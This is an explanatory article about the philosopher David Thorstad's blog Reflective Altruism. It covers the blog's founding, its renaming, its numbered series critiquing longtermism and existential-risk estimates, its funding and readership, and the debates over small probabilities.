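# David Thorstad's blog Reflective Altruism: its aims, its series and its readers

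## What is Reflective Altruism, and why did Thorstad start it?

Reflective Altruism is a blog in which the philosopher David Thorstad uses academic research to evaluate the views and practices of the effective altruism movement. He started it in late 2022, while he held a research post at Oxford, and called it Ineffective Altruism until the spring of 2023. Most of its posts belong to long numbered series, and in several of these he restates his journal papers for a wider audience.

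### The ideas under discussion

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and acts on the results. The philosopher Richard Chappell, who defends the movement, writes in *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (2023) that in practice this means trying to get the greatest philanthropic return on one's moral effort.

Longtermism is the view that in a large class of decisions, the best option is the one that is best for the long-term future. Many effective altruists hold this view, though effective altruism doesn't require it. The case for it rests largely on the fact that far more people may live in the future than are alive today. Thorstad once told a reader that the number of potential future people is so large that he didn't know how to say it.

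An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A disaster that ruined billions of lives would not be an existential catastrophe if humanity recovered. Longtermists count an existential catastrophe as many orders of magnitude worse than such a disaster, so it matters a great deal which of the two a danger threatens. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) cites two high estimates of the risk by 2100. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction. Thorstad thinks such figures are much too high, and he writes the blog partly to explain why.

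### Thorstad's career

Thorstad earned a bachelor's degree in philosophy and mathematics at Haverford College in 2012 and a doctorate in philosophy at Harvard in May 2020. His academic research is on bounded rationality, the study of how agents with limited time, information and computing power should think and choose. Over time he has connected it with questions about altruistic decisions and new technologies.

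Thorstad spent the summer of 2019 as a visiting fellow at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), an Oxford research institute on how to do good most effectively. According to his curriculum vitae, he returned in July 2020 as a postdoctoral research fellow, added an unpaid junior research fellowship at Kellogg College that October, and left in August 2023 to become an assistant professor of philosophy at Vanderbilt University in Nashville. He still held that post in August 2026, according to Vanderbilt's *Faculty* page.

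The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. In its account of its history, it describes its mission as working on the unresolved questions that matter most to people who want to do the most good, and getting other academics to work on them too. Its publications include *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, as well as Thorstad's papers against the singularity hypothesis (the idea that self-improving AI will rapidly far outstrip human intelligence) and on mistakes in how people calculate the value of reducing existential risk. Thorstad also edited *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025) with Greaves and Jacob Barrett. He published much of his case against longtermism while employed at GPI, where it was a central research topic.

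### The founding and the stated aims

On 12 August 2022, Thorstad published a post on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main public discussion site, setting out the argument of his paper on existential risk pessimism. The post appears on the Forum's page for a contest it hosted that year for criticism of effective altruism. A few months later, the argument became the blog's first long series.

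Thorstad announced the blog on the Forum on 20 December 2022, when it already had ten posts in four series. He probably started it only a few weeks earlier. He initially planned to post two or three times a week, which would put the first post in late November, and in mid-May 2023 he described the blog as five months old.

In *New blog*, Thorstad (2022) promised long discussions that would run over many posts, draw on academic research, and come from someone who shares "a number of important views and methods with many effective altruists". He warned that a post would take twenty or thirty minutes to read, that the posts in a series would overlap, and that anyone who disliked philosophy or preferred standalone pieces should probably look elsewhere. He also discouraged readers who wanted to know why a person with little in common with effective altruists might worry about the movement.

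Thorstad had already posted on the Forum and won prizes there. He said he started a new site because an academic should write for a broad audience. He hoped that effective altruists would read and argue with him, but he also wanted to reach people who would never visit the Forum.

Thorstad expected some readers to suspect that the blog was a joke at effective altruism's expense, and answered "Absolutely not". He wrote that he was not trying to ridicule the movement, persuade people to leave it or help destroy it, and that he would count the blog a success if some posts helped others to do good better. As evidence of good faith, he listed his years at GPI, almost a dozen workshops he had organized on global priorities research, talks at the movement's conferences, and consulting for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker close to the movement. He added that he was writing in a personal capacity,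 that his views were not those of GPI or Oxford, and that many of them differed strongly from the views of some of his colleagues.

Thorstad shares effective altruism's aim of doing good better and much of its philosophy, but he does not consider himself part of the movement. When a reader asked him in May 2023 why he did not copy every post to the Forum, he replied, "I'm not an effective altruist", and said he needed to keep some distance, both in whom he answers to and in how people see him.

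### Shared premises, disputed conclusions

In *Blog update*, Thorstad (2023) named the philosophical views he accepts or is sympathetic to. Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on the value of its outcomes. Totalism is the view that a population is better the more total wellbeing it contains, so adding people with good lives improves the world. Expected value maximization is the rule of choosing, under uncertainty, the option whose possible outcomes have the highest total value when each is weighted by its probability. Fanaticism, in the technical sense used here, is the view that for any guaranteed good, however great, a minuscule chance of something sufficiently better is worth more.

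Together, these views seem to lead straight to longtermism. Totalism gives full weight to the lives of people who do not yet exist. Expected value maximization multiplies that enormous stake by our chance of affecting it, and fanaticism rules out dismissing that chance as too small. In *Blog update*, his end-of-year report on the blog, Thorstad (2024) recalled that when he came to Oxford in 2020, many people there believed the package led "almost inevitably" to longtermism. He wrote that his research on the subject has mainly aimed to show how someone who likes science, mathematics, decision theory and most of the consequentialist package might remain unconvinced.

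A critic could instead attack the values themselves. Someone who denies that adding happy people makes the world better can reject many longtermist arguments much more quickly, but the longtermist can answer that the two of them have different values, and the conversation tends to stall there. Thorstad gives up this quicker argument by granting the values, which moves the dispute to questions that longtermists have to care about given those values: how likely extinction is this century, whether the risk will fall later, and how much anyone now alive can affect what happens in a thousand years.

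One example is his argument that existential risk pessimism, the view that the risk is high, does not strengthen the case for reducing that risk and can weaken it. In a short piece for the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre, Thorstad set out the more natural view that it does strengthen the case, then remarked that "every word in the previous paragraph is false". A simple model shows why. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, for ever, and each century humanity survives is worth the same, the expected number of centuries survived is 0.8 divided by 0.2, which is four. Removing this century's risk altogether raises the number to five. If the risk is only 1% a century, removing this century's risk raises the expected number from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, so the higher estimate of risk adds nothing to the value of the work. It makes smaller efforts less valuable,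 because surviving this century is worth less when later centuries are just as dangerous. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point gains a full century if the background risk is 1%, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20%.

That calculation is consistent with the views that future people matter and that one should multiply values by probabilities. A longtermist who wants to avoid its conclusion has to change its empirical assumptions. Thorstad argues that the only change that would work is to adopt the time of perils hypothesis, the claim that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. He doubts that claim, so the disagreement is now about how existential risk will change over time.

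One drawback of this approach is that a reader who rejects totalism, or who thinks that tiny probabilities deserve no weight, may wonder why anyone needs so elaborate a refutation. On his EA Forum profile, Thorstad says that journals most often reject his papers on effective altruism because referees or editors find the positions he criticizes too weak to deserve an answer. One editor, at a leading journal in the philosophy of science, complained of "silly napkin-math" in those positions and worried that a rebuttal could lend them legitimacy. Thorstad has also said that scholars gain more prestige from writing about subjects such as feminism or Marxism than from working out what either implies for effective altruism, and that few will spend years learning about the movement in order to criticize it well. He hoped that the blog would help to supply such criticism.

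Thorstad also has doubts about how effective altruists argue, beyond his doubts about longtermism and risk estimates. In a reply to a reader under the December 2022 announcement, he suggested several topics for later posts. He thought that effective altruists might place too little trust in outside experts, that their standards of evidence were too low, and that their practice of attaching a numerical probability to each belief was often harmful. He also thought they gave too much weight to unpublished reports and blog posts, and added, "I do see the irony in this statement". He does not object to probabilistic reasoning in general. He told the same reader that he was fairly sympathetic to the broad Bayesian view that beliefs come in degrees and that people should revise them as evidence arrives.

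### From Ineffective to Reflective Altruism

Within three hours of the announcement, Forum user Noah Scales objected to the blog's first title, Ineffective Altruism. He complained that a blog with that name ought to attack the movement's prevailing views, but the posts on climate change only set Ord's book *The Precipice* against a report by John Halstead, another effective altruist. Scales noted that both men see climate change as less threatening than mainstream climate researchers do. He suggested that Thorstad replace the ironic title with an earnest one if he meant to go on like this.

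Thorstad replied eleven minutes later and kept the title. His first thought was to make the posts fit it better, so he promised sharper criticisms and wondered whether he should "punch things up a bit".

Thorstad eventually changed the name. He wrote in May 2023 that he had done little to test the original title on anyone, and that it "hit much harder than I had intended", giving readers the wrong idea of the blog's content and intellectual seriousness. It also overlapped with some earlier online discourse that he had not known about and did not want people to associate with him. Scales had also seen a mismatch between the title and the posts, but had faulted the posts for being too mild rather than the title for being too harsh. Thorstad credited readers' feedback for the change, and chose "Reflective" to convey that he meant to use academic research to reflect on questions that the movement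 raises.

The blog kept its old address, ineffectivealtruismblog.com, after it was renamed. A commenter pointed this out and noted that reflectivealtruism.com was available. Thorstad, who said he was not good at technology, worried that a move would break the many links between his posts. He finished the migration in 2024 and reported it that December.

### What the blog costs

In mid-2023, Thorstad asked for $1,000 to run the blog for two years, none of it as salary. He made the request on Manifund, a website where people post projects and donors fund them publicly. He estimated his yearly costs at about $250 for web hosting, $100 for Twitter and $200 for the text-to-speech software that produces audio versions of the posts. A graphic designer had made the logo for free. Thorstad cautioned donors who believe that near-term existential risk is very high that, in their view, "I might be among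 the worst people ever born".

Within twelve hours, Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, had given Thorstad $2,000. Chen disagreed with him on many points but thought it good that someone was keeping effective altruist and longtermist causes honest. He agreed with Thorstad about the lack of peer review in the movement's publications, but not with his criticism of Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford that an effective altruist organization had bought for conferences. Chen later thought that he had been hasty and might have given $1,000 instead, but he did not reduce the donation. The public ledger on Thorstad's Manifund profile lists only the donation and a withdrawal of the same amount.

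Thorstad told donors that he was taking no other funding for the blog. Some of the money for his academic work, too, has come from people who worry about the dangers he plays down. He has thanked the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, for funding his paper criticizing mathematical arguments that AI systems will tend to seek power.

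## How are the numbered series organized?

Thorstad gives each long argument its own numbered series. Each post's title includes the series name, the part number and the subject, as in "Exaggerating the risks (Part 13: Ord on Biorisk)". He works on several series at once, so there can be long gaps between parts. Part 7 of "Billionaire philanthropy", for example, came after what he called "a long hiatus".

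### From four series to fourteen

The blog had four series in December 2022 and six by May 2023. One of the six, "Academic papers", grouped a sub-series on Thorstad's own paper about existential risk pessimism with another on a book of essays by critics of effective altruism. In his May update, Thorstad worried that he had drifted away from academic papers and books, the material he is best placed to discuss. He planned to write about three more of his own papers and to start a series on papers by other people.

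By December 2024, all four plans had become series, and Thorstad listed thirteen series with about eighty parts in total. Five of the thirteen were new that year. The folder was gone, and its two sub-series were now separate series. A fourteenth series, "Getting it right", followed in April 2025.

The counts below are for December 2024, except where a later date is given.

| Series | Subject | Parts | Status |
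|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils | His paper on high risk estimates and the value of reducing risk | 9 | Complete |
| Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk | His paper on how people calculate that value | 5 | Complete |
| Against the singularity hypothesis | His paper on self-improving AI | 6 | Complete |
| The scope of longtermism | His paper on how many decisions longtermism covers | 3 | About halfway through the paper |
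| Academics review What we owe the future | Reviews of William MacAskill's book on longtermism | 3 | Paused |
| The good it promises | A volume of essays against effective altruism | 7 | Paused, probably finished |
| Papers I learned from | Papers by other scholars | 3 | Continuing |
| Exaggerating the risks | Estimates of particular existential risks | 17 (20 by January 2026) | Continuing |
| Billionaire philanthropy | Large donors and their influence | 7 | Continuing, low priority |
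| Belonging | Inclusion and mistreatment in the movement | 4 | Paused |
| Epistemics | How the movement forms its beliefs | 8 (10 by December 2025) | Continuing |
| Human biodiversity | Race science in and around the movement | 4 | Continuing |
| Harms | The costs of work on existential risk | 4 | Continuing |
| Getting it right | Things effective altruists do well | At least 4 | Begun April 2025 |

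### Series on his own papers

Thorstad calls himself mostly a traditional academic, and thinks much of his academic work is significantly better than his blogging. Four of the series are meant to make that work easier to read, and they follow the papers closely. In the nine-part series on existential risk pessimism, for instance, he sets out the problem, discusses solutions that fail, and reaches the time of perils hypothesis in Part 3. He then discusses three arguments for that hypothesis, one per post: that settling space will make humanity safe, that societies will spend more on safety as they grow richer, and that humanity will grow wiser. The last three parts cover an application to the cost-effectiveness of biosecurity, wider implications, and replies to objections.

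Thorstad credits Toby Ord with a substantial fraction of the models in that paper. Elsewhere on the blog, he criticizes Ord's risk estimates more often than any other author's.

A series can also include material that a journal would not print. Thorstad planned a series on his paper about power-seeking AI and meant to include an early theorem from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, because he expected referees to cut his discussion of it from the paper.

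Thorstad intends the papers to form a cumulative case. He is writing a book, *Beyond longtermism*, around what he calls the shedding zeroes strategy. Longtermists typically say that their best projects are many orders of magnitude better than the alternatives. He doubts that any single objection could close such a gap, so he combines several, each of which would take some zeroes off the claimed advantage. Two of these objections come from the series on the scope of longtermism. One is that the probability of a very large effect on the far future may shrink faster than the size of the effect grows. The other is that an act's possible good and bad effects on the distant future may largely cancel out.

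### One paper in five posts

Thorstad turned a paper into the series on moral mathematics. Part 1 appeared on the blog on 27 May 2023, before even a working version of the paper was online, and Eevee and Thorstad (2023) copied the post to the EA Forum on 3 July.

In that first part of *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad starts from two estimates of the value of reducing existential risk that he thinks are too high by many orders of magnitude. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill calculated that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids saved lives at an expected cost of fourteen cents each. In a 2013 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for the next billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or a little over 10¹⁶ lives of present length. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸),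 an apparently trivial amount, would then be worth a hundred million lives.

Thorstad accepts the multiplication but objects to the size of the reduction, which looks tiny only because of how Bostrom describes it.

"Reducing a risk by 10%" has two meanings. A relative reduction removes a tenth of the existing risk, so a risk of 80% falls to 72%. An absolute reduction removes ten percentage points, so the same risk falls to 70%. Bostrom has to mean an absolute reduction, since otherwise he would also need to multiply by the current level of risk. Thorstad does not contest this reading, which inflates the estimate only slightly if the current risk is as high as many effective altruists believe.

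The period matters far more. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives are spread over a billion years, and an intervention can take credit for them only if it raises the chance that humanity survives the whole of that time. A billion years is ten million centuries. If the risk of extinction in each century is r, the cumulative risk over n centuries is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With n at ten million, this is almost exactly one unless r is tiny. At a risk of 10% a century, the chance of lasting the full billion years has more than 450,000 zeros after the decimal point. For that chance to reach 10⁻⁸, which seems to be all Bostrom asks, every one of the ten million centuries would have to be extraordinarily safe. Thorstad puts the tolerable risk at about 1.6 in a million per century, and describes this as a cut of more than 100,000-fold from 10%.

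His arithmetic is slightly off. The formula gives a risk of about 1.8 in a million, a reduction of about 54,000-fold. The correction barely weakens his argument, because few readers of "one millionth of one percentage point" will imagine a world that is permanently tens of thousands of times safer than this one.

Bostrom's claim is therefore true as stated, but Thorstad calls it "badly misleading". He also argues for discussing risk per century because people alive now can reduce the risk in their own century and perhaps, with luck, in the next few. They have no comparable way of predictably changing the risk nine million centuries from now, so an estimate that depends on doing so is of little use to a donor judging any project on offer.

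A reader on the Forum objected that the risk need not stay constant. Suppose humanity faces ten centuries with a 10% chance of extinction in each, and then a risk of one in a million per century. The expected future now contains about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ lives, even after allowing for the dangerous period. Cutting this century's risk by one part in a hundred million, in relative terms, is then worth roughly 390,000 lives. The reader gave this model only a 5% chance of being right, which still leaves about 19,000. (The reader's own totals were between three and four times higher, apparently through a slip.)

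This is a good objection, and Thorstad doesn't answer it in Part 1. The model is a version of the time of perils hypothesis, and another reader pointed to Thorstad's earlier paper on it. Readers who find that paper convincing will think Bostrom's figure is badly inflated, but those who give the hypothesis even a modest probability can accept everything in Part 1 about cumulative risk and still think that small reductions in risk are enormously valuable.

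The remaining parts cover two more mistakes. One is ignoring background risk, meaning the other dangers that could later destroy the people an intervention saves. The other is neglecting population dynamics, which might leave the future population far smaller than Bostrom assumes. People were still replying to the argument two and a half years later, including Bentham's Bulldog (2025) in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*.

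### Readings of other scholars

Three series are about other people's work. In "Academics review What we owe the future", Thorstad draws lessons from reviews of MacAskill's book by the philosophers Kieran Setiya, Richard Chappell and Regina Rini. The reviews he picks are not all hostile, and Chappell found much to like in the book. In 2023, with the series paused, Thorstad intended to resume it once scholarly journals had published their reviews, but by the end of 2024 he expected the pause to last, partly because the book was no longer new and partly because many later reviews had not impressed him.

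"The good it promises" takes its name from *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, a collection of critical essays by scholars and activists. Many of the chapters Thorstad chose concern animals. They include Simone de Lima on colonialism in vegan advocacy and Carol J. Adams on what animal advocates could learn from feminist care ethics. Most of these writers hold views far from Thorstad's consequentialism, so the series includes objections he would be unlikely to make.

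Thorstad began the series "Papers I learned from" with Harry Lloyd's defense of giving some extra weight to the near future simply because it is near. He then turned to Richard Pettigrew's argument that, on some leading theories of risk-averse choice, an altruist should prefer to hasten human extinction. In Part 3, Nikhil Venkatesh and Kacper Kowalczyk present their reply to Pettigrew themselves. Thorstad liked having guests write enough to arrange for another, Dmitri Gallow, to write about whether AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same means.

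### Exaggerating the risks

The longest series, "Exaggerating the risks", is not based on a paper and has no planned end. In it, Thorstad checks the evidence for published estimates of existential risk, one danger at a time. The parts are numbered consecutively throughout, though he later divided them into sub-series, as he told his donors on his Manifund page, *Reflective altruism*.

After an introduction, the series turns to climate change in Parts 2 to 5. Thorstad argues that Ord gave too little support for his estimate of the risk. He then uses John Halstead's report to examine the ways warming might end civilization: crop failure and heat stress in Part 3, sea level rise and tipping points in Part 4, and a runaway greenhouse effect in Part 5. He concludes that high estimates of near-term existential risk from climate change have no credible scientific basis.

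Climate change was a convenient place to begin because the estimates can be checked against a large scientific literature. Thorstad thinks that people concerned about existential risk tend to settle on dangers that have no such literature, a tendency he calls "regression to the inscrutable". This also makes his own task harder as the series goes on. Showing that an estimate lacks evidence does not show that the danger is small, and the less anyone can measure, the more his case depends on who bears the burden of proof.

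Parts 6 to 8 deal with a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe. Parts 6 and 7 were out by mid-May 2023. Part 7 covers instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same things useful, including power.

Nine parts on biological risks followed. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) considers Ord's argument that cheaper biotechnology will give thousands or millions of times more people access to dangerous tools, making it more likely that one of them wants to kill everyone. He responds to MacAskill in Part 14. In Parts 15 and 16, both from 2024, he examines claims that large language models could help someone cause a biological catastrophe, and he closes the sub-series with general lessons in Part 17.

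At the end of 2024, Thorstad was unsure where to go next. More posts on AI seemed the natural continuation, but he felt his papers already covered most of what he was comfortable saying about it. He was inclined to write instead about past mistakes, such as old fears about self-replicating nanobots and the history of panics over technology. He returned to AI anyway. Part 20, which appeared on the EA Forum on 1 January 2026, is about one of the models behind the dates in *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years. The model, called "benchmarks and gaps", estimates when AI will master a set of research tasks, then adds time for the differences between those tasks and real work.

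Some evidence supports the forecasters on the speed of progress. METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, has found that the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time is growing exponentially. But a computer or an examiner can check the answers to those tasks, so the finding is less directly relevant to the "gaps", or to whether fast progress would lead to catastrophe.

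### Series on the movement's conduct

The other six series are more about how effective altruists behave and the burdens their projects place on other people. "Billionaire philanthropy" grew out of the movement's dependence on a few very rich donors. Thorstad discusses whether their giving is compatible with democracy, where the money comes from, why they give it, and how much say they should keep over its use. One part is about "patient philanthropy", which means investing a fortune for a long time before spending it.

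Thorstad wrote "Belonging" in response to events. The first three parts cover a racist email that Bostrom wrote in the 1990s, which became public in January 2023, and the movement's reaction to it. The fourth covers a *TIME* magazine investigation into sexual harassment and abuse. Thorstad was glad that he had no reason to add to the series in 2024, but he began "Human biodiversity" that year. Its name is a term that supporters use for what he regards as modern race science. After an introduction, he discusses the Manifest conferences of 2023 and 2024 and the writers Richard Hanania and Scott Alexander.

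"Epistemics" is about habits of argument. Thorstad covers peer review, deference to authority, the use of examples, and the decline of cost-effectiveness analysis in a movement that once prized it. He also uses the series to answer critics. In Part 10, he responds to Chappell and Bentham's Bulldog, who both argued that even a small chance of an enormous future can justify longtermist work.

In "Harms", Thorstad considers what could go wrong if people acted on high estimates of existential risk. They might neglect other problems, accept more surveillance, hold back useful technology or increase inequality. These harms matter to his larger argument because the calculations he criticizes usually weigh a vast benefit against only the price of a project. "Getting it right" adds some balance by discussing what effective altruists do well. Thorstad had spoken in 2022 about ten such things and hoped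 to give many of them a full post.

### Recaps, length and pace

A typical post opens with a quotation from the person Thorstad is about to discuss, then gives a link to an audio version and a recap of the series so far. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad (2025) defines the subject of the series and then summarizes all nine earlier parts in eight short paragraphs, most of them a single sentence. A newcomer can therefore start with Part 10, but regular readers have a slightly longer recap to skip with each new part.

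Thorstad's posts became longer and less frequent. He dropped his plan to post two or three times a week because most readers did not want to hear from him so often and disliked getting a long argument in small pieces. By May 2023 he was publishing once a week, often at 3,000 to 5,000 words. He warned then that he might have to slow down, because he had heard that the first year of a tenure-track job is "quite brutal". In 2024, after settling at Vanderbilt, he cut back to one post every two weeks because he no longer trusted himself to write good ones weekly.

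Thorstad began making audio versions of his posts in about March 2023. Several readers had told him that they found long posts easier to listen to, and text-to-speech software had become good enough to read them. A few technical posts have no audio version because the software handles them badly.

Thorstad had feared that the material would be too demanding. In May 2023, he reported that difficult posts had mostly not driven readers away. If anything, the lighter series, which he had written partly to fill the gaps between harder posts, were losing traffic. He published no figures, and people who found the blog too hard may have left before he could count them. Still, he concluded that he could stop worrying about difficulty.

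## Who reads the blog, and how does it reach the EA Forum?

Almost everything known about the blog's readers comes from Thorstad. While the blog still had its first title, he wrote in a Forum comment that he tracked where his readers came from, and that many of them, perhaps most, were effective altruists who often read his criticisms from beginning to end. In his update of 14 May 2023, he wrote with more confidence that most of his readers were effective altruists, "often quite engaged ones". In *Getting it right (Part 4)*, which reached the Forum in March 2026, Thorstad (2026) made the weaker claim that "many, if not most" were.

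There seem to be no public figures for visits or subscribers, so outsiders cannot check these statements or tell whether the audience has grown. The statements are easy to believe, though, because Thorstad writes at length about the internal debates of one movement and announces his new series on that movement's main forum. It is much less clear whether he also reaches people who would never visit the Forum, as he hoped to in 2022.

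At first, Thorstad thought that people would read the blog if he simply wrote it. By May 2023 he had learned that he also had to publicize it, which he was doing through Forum updates and a Twitter account. He had a Facebook page too, but it was so inactive that he was embarrassed to link to it. Thorstad later told his donors on Manifund that the blog grew mainly through word of mouth and mentions on other sites. He liked this because it brought him interested readers. Growth of this kind probably also brings him more readers like the ones he already has.

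Thorstad also reaches people through podcasts and talks. By December 2024, he had appeared on *The Gradient* and Nick Anyos's *Critiques of EA*, and was due to record an episode of *Bio(un)ethical* with Leah Pierson and Sophie Gibert the next month. He also listed recordings of talks on four of his papers. Most of the talks were given at effective altruist conferences, an AI safety reading group or a workshop on global priorities research. Only the one at the Australian National University had no obvious link to the movement or its causes.

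### How posts get to the Forum

In 2023, Thorstad declined to copy every post to the Forum himself, but he had no objection to other people copying posts they liked. He was glad that some had already done so.

In those years, Thorstad himself mostly posted news about the blog on the Forum. He announced it in December 2022, then posted updates that listed the series and asked for suggestions. Readers shared the blog's posts as linkposts, which are Forum posts that link to, and often reproduce, a text first published elsewhere. Eevee, for example, posted copies of the series on moral mathematics.

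Another reader copied "Epistemics" Part 2 to the Forum. In it, Thorstad examines two examples that writers on biological risk often use. One is the idea that a little more money for enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty against stockpiling such weapons, would make the world much safer. Thorstad answers that the treaty's weakness is well known and that governments have resisted attempts to strengthen it. The other is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out sarin attacks in the 1990s, which some writers say wanted to kill everyone. Thorstad points out that its followers expected to survive and rebuild the world. The reader who posted the piece thought it showed that effective altruists needed better arguments, but added that a group trying to kill everyone else might end up killing its own members too.

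More recently, someone has been copying posts to the Forum through an account named "Unofficial Reflective Altruism Cross-Poster". Its copy of *Epistemics (Part 10)* ends with a note that the account is not affiliated with the blog or with Thorstad, and a link for readers who would rather comment on the blog. The account posted Part 10 on the day Thorstad published it. It also copies older posts, and in January 2026 it followed with Part 6 of the same series, which was more than a year old.

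"Getting it right" Part 4 appears among Thorstad's own posts on his Forum profile, so he has put at least one full part of a series on the Forum himself. He now says there that he tries to post on the Forum when possible and always appreciates cross-posts, which is a modest change from his position in 2023. Other people still do much of the copying.

The table gives some scores for these posts. Karma is the Forum's score for a post or comment, based on readers' votes.

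| Post | Who put it on the Forum | When | Karma, and date of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog update | Thorstad | 14 May 2023 | 165 (undated) |
| Blog update | Thorstad | 15 December 2024 | 98 (undated) |
| "Epistemics" Part 10 | Unofficial cross-poster | 26 December 2025 | 34 (31 December 2025) |
| "Exaggerating the risks" Part 20 | Unofficial cross-poster | 1 January 2026 | 14 (about June 2026) |
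| "Epistemics" Part 6 | Unofficial cross-poster | 5 January 2026 | 23 (about June 2026) |
| "Getting it right" Part 4 | Thorstad | March 2026 | 62 (11 April 2026) |

These numbers are a poor measure of how many people read the blog. Many people read without voting, and scores change over time. Part 10 had 22 points within two days of appearing on the Forum and 34 three days later, while an undated listing gives it 26. A high score also doesn't mean that a post was much discussed. In April 2026, the only comment under "Getting it right" Part 4 was an automatic summary from the Forum's staff, while Part 10, with about half the score, had a long and sometimes bad-tempered argument in its comments.

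### Credit for listening to critics

In the part that Thorstad posted himself, he praises the movement. He starts from a theory that Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber defend in *The Enigma of Reason*, that people reason largely to argue for what they or their group already believe. Someone reasoning alone will therefore tend to favor their own side. A group can do better, because its members criticize one another's arguments and most people can recognize a good argument. But this works only if the members disagree to begin with and feel free to say so. Like-minded people tend to argue themselves into more extreme and more confident views.

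On this theory, effective altruists need their critics, and Thorstad thinks they treat critics unusually well. He counts at least 115 Forum posts that discuss his work, and effective altruists often invite him to speak and ask him questions afterwards. He also mentions the Forum's $120,000 criticism contest in 2022 and Open Philanthropy's $225,000 contest in 2023 for challenges to its views on AI. He admits that many critics feel they have been treated less well than they would like, but says he does not do half as much to promote criticism of his own views.

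Thorstad has a reason to speak well of the movement here, since its donors have supported his work. His count also includes posts that reject what he says. Still, few movements pay people to criticize them, and the evidence that this one does is independent of his own experience.

### The argument over small probabilities

The argument under "Epistemics" Part 10 began with a paper in which Thorstad called the arguments for the time of perils hypothesis inconclusive. Chappell replied on his own blog, in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, that this was not enough to defeat longtermism.

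To illustrate Chappell's point, suppose a donor is 99% confident in a model on which a project is worth one unit, and 1% confident in a model on which it is worth a million. The expected value is about 10,001 units, nearly all of it from the model the donor thinks is almost certainly wrong. If the donor becomes 99.9% confident in the first model, the expected value is still about 1,001. A critic who wants to show that the stakes are low therefore has to show that the high-stakes model is vanishingly unlikely. Chappell allowed one exception, where an equally large possibility on the other side cancels out the first.

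The blogger Bentham's Bulldog used bigger numbers. If there is a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² happy people, the expected number is 10⁴⁸, so cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ still adds 10²⁸ expected lives.

In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad calls this way of arguing "the nontrivial probability gambit". He has argued that several claims behind longtermism are implausible from the start and that nobody has given enough evidence for them. Someone who uses the gambit gives the claim a modest probability and argues that this is enough because the stakes are so large, without directly disputing either of his points.

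Thorstad complains that anyone can invent a possible future. Pascal's Wager is the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it reasonable to believe in God, and a standard reply is that one can just as easily imagine a god who punishes believers. In the same spirit, Thorstad invents the "time of carols", a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. The right response is that this future is absurd, and it would be silly to balance it by inventing another that is as good as this one is bad. He concludes that people who rely on the time of perils hypothesis also have to argue that it is plausible.

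He adds that probabilities can be as extreme as stakes. He would happily give the time of carols a chance below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The probabilities of mutually exclusive futures can't add up to more than one, so most of the countless detailed futures that people could describe must have a probability of almost zero. The versions of the time of perils hypothesis behind the largest estimates are quite detailed. In these versions, the risk per century is perhaps 10–20% now, falls by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stays low for a million or a billion years. Thorstad doesn't think this combination obviously deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻¹⁵.

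The arithmetic is right, but probabilities that add up to one can be very unevenly spread, and a great many detailed futures would count as a time of perils. David Mathers, a regular commenter, gave several reasons to think a time of perils far more likely than the carols. The best is that people generally don't want to die, so they are likely to go on trying to keep the risk low, whereas hardly anyone will ever want endless carols.

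Thorstad next objects to using the gambit repeatedly. Longtermists may need it separately for the time of perils, the size of the future population, and disputed views in ethics and decision theory. Three days after applying it to Thorstad's mathematics, Bentham's Bulldog used it to defend fanaticism. If each use means accepting an independent 1% chance, a dozen uses divide a project's value by 10²⁴. The 10²⁸ lives in the example above become 10,000, which ordinary charities can compete with.

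These discounts matter more for people who do not simply maximize expected value. Some of them ignore chances below a certain threshold, which the philosopher Bradley Monton sets at 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Greaves and MacAskill argue that longtermist projects easily clear such thresholds, since a well-spent billion dollars might have at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. Thorstad thinks their argument leaves out uncertainty about the other claims and the moral theory. That figure would have to be multiplied by 1% six times to fall below Monton's threshold. For people who believe they have competing duties, such as to those close to them, longtermist projects may have to be much better than the alternatives, which also leaves less room for discounts.

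Chappell answered a little over an hour after the post reached the Forum. He said that Thorstad had badly misread him, and that he had been explaining how expected value works, not arguing for any particular probability. His 1% was only an illustration. He was criticizing an error he saw in Thorstad's paper and now called the "best model fallacy": deciding which model is most likely to be true, then calculating expected value from that model alone. He quoted a passage in which Thorstad concludes from the time of perils hypothesis being "probably false" that reducing existential risk may not be overwhelmingly important. He didn't think the time of carols undermined his argument, because he found it much less credible than the time of perils and had already made an exception for possibilities that cancel out.

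Mathers thought that Thorstad obviously understood expected value, so the real dispute had to be about how low the probability was. After rereading the paper, he conceded that it did not clearly show that Thorstad was aware of Chappell's point, but he attributed this to carelessness.

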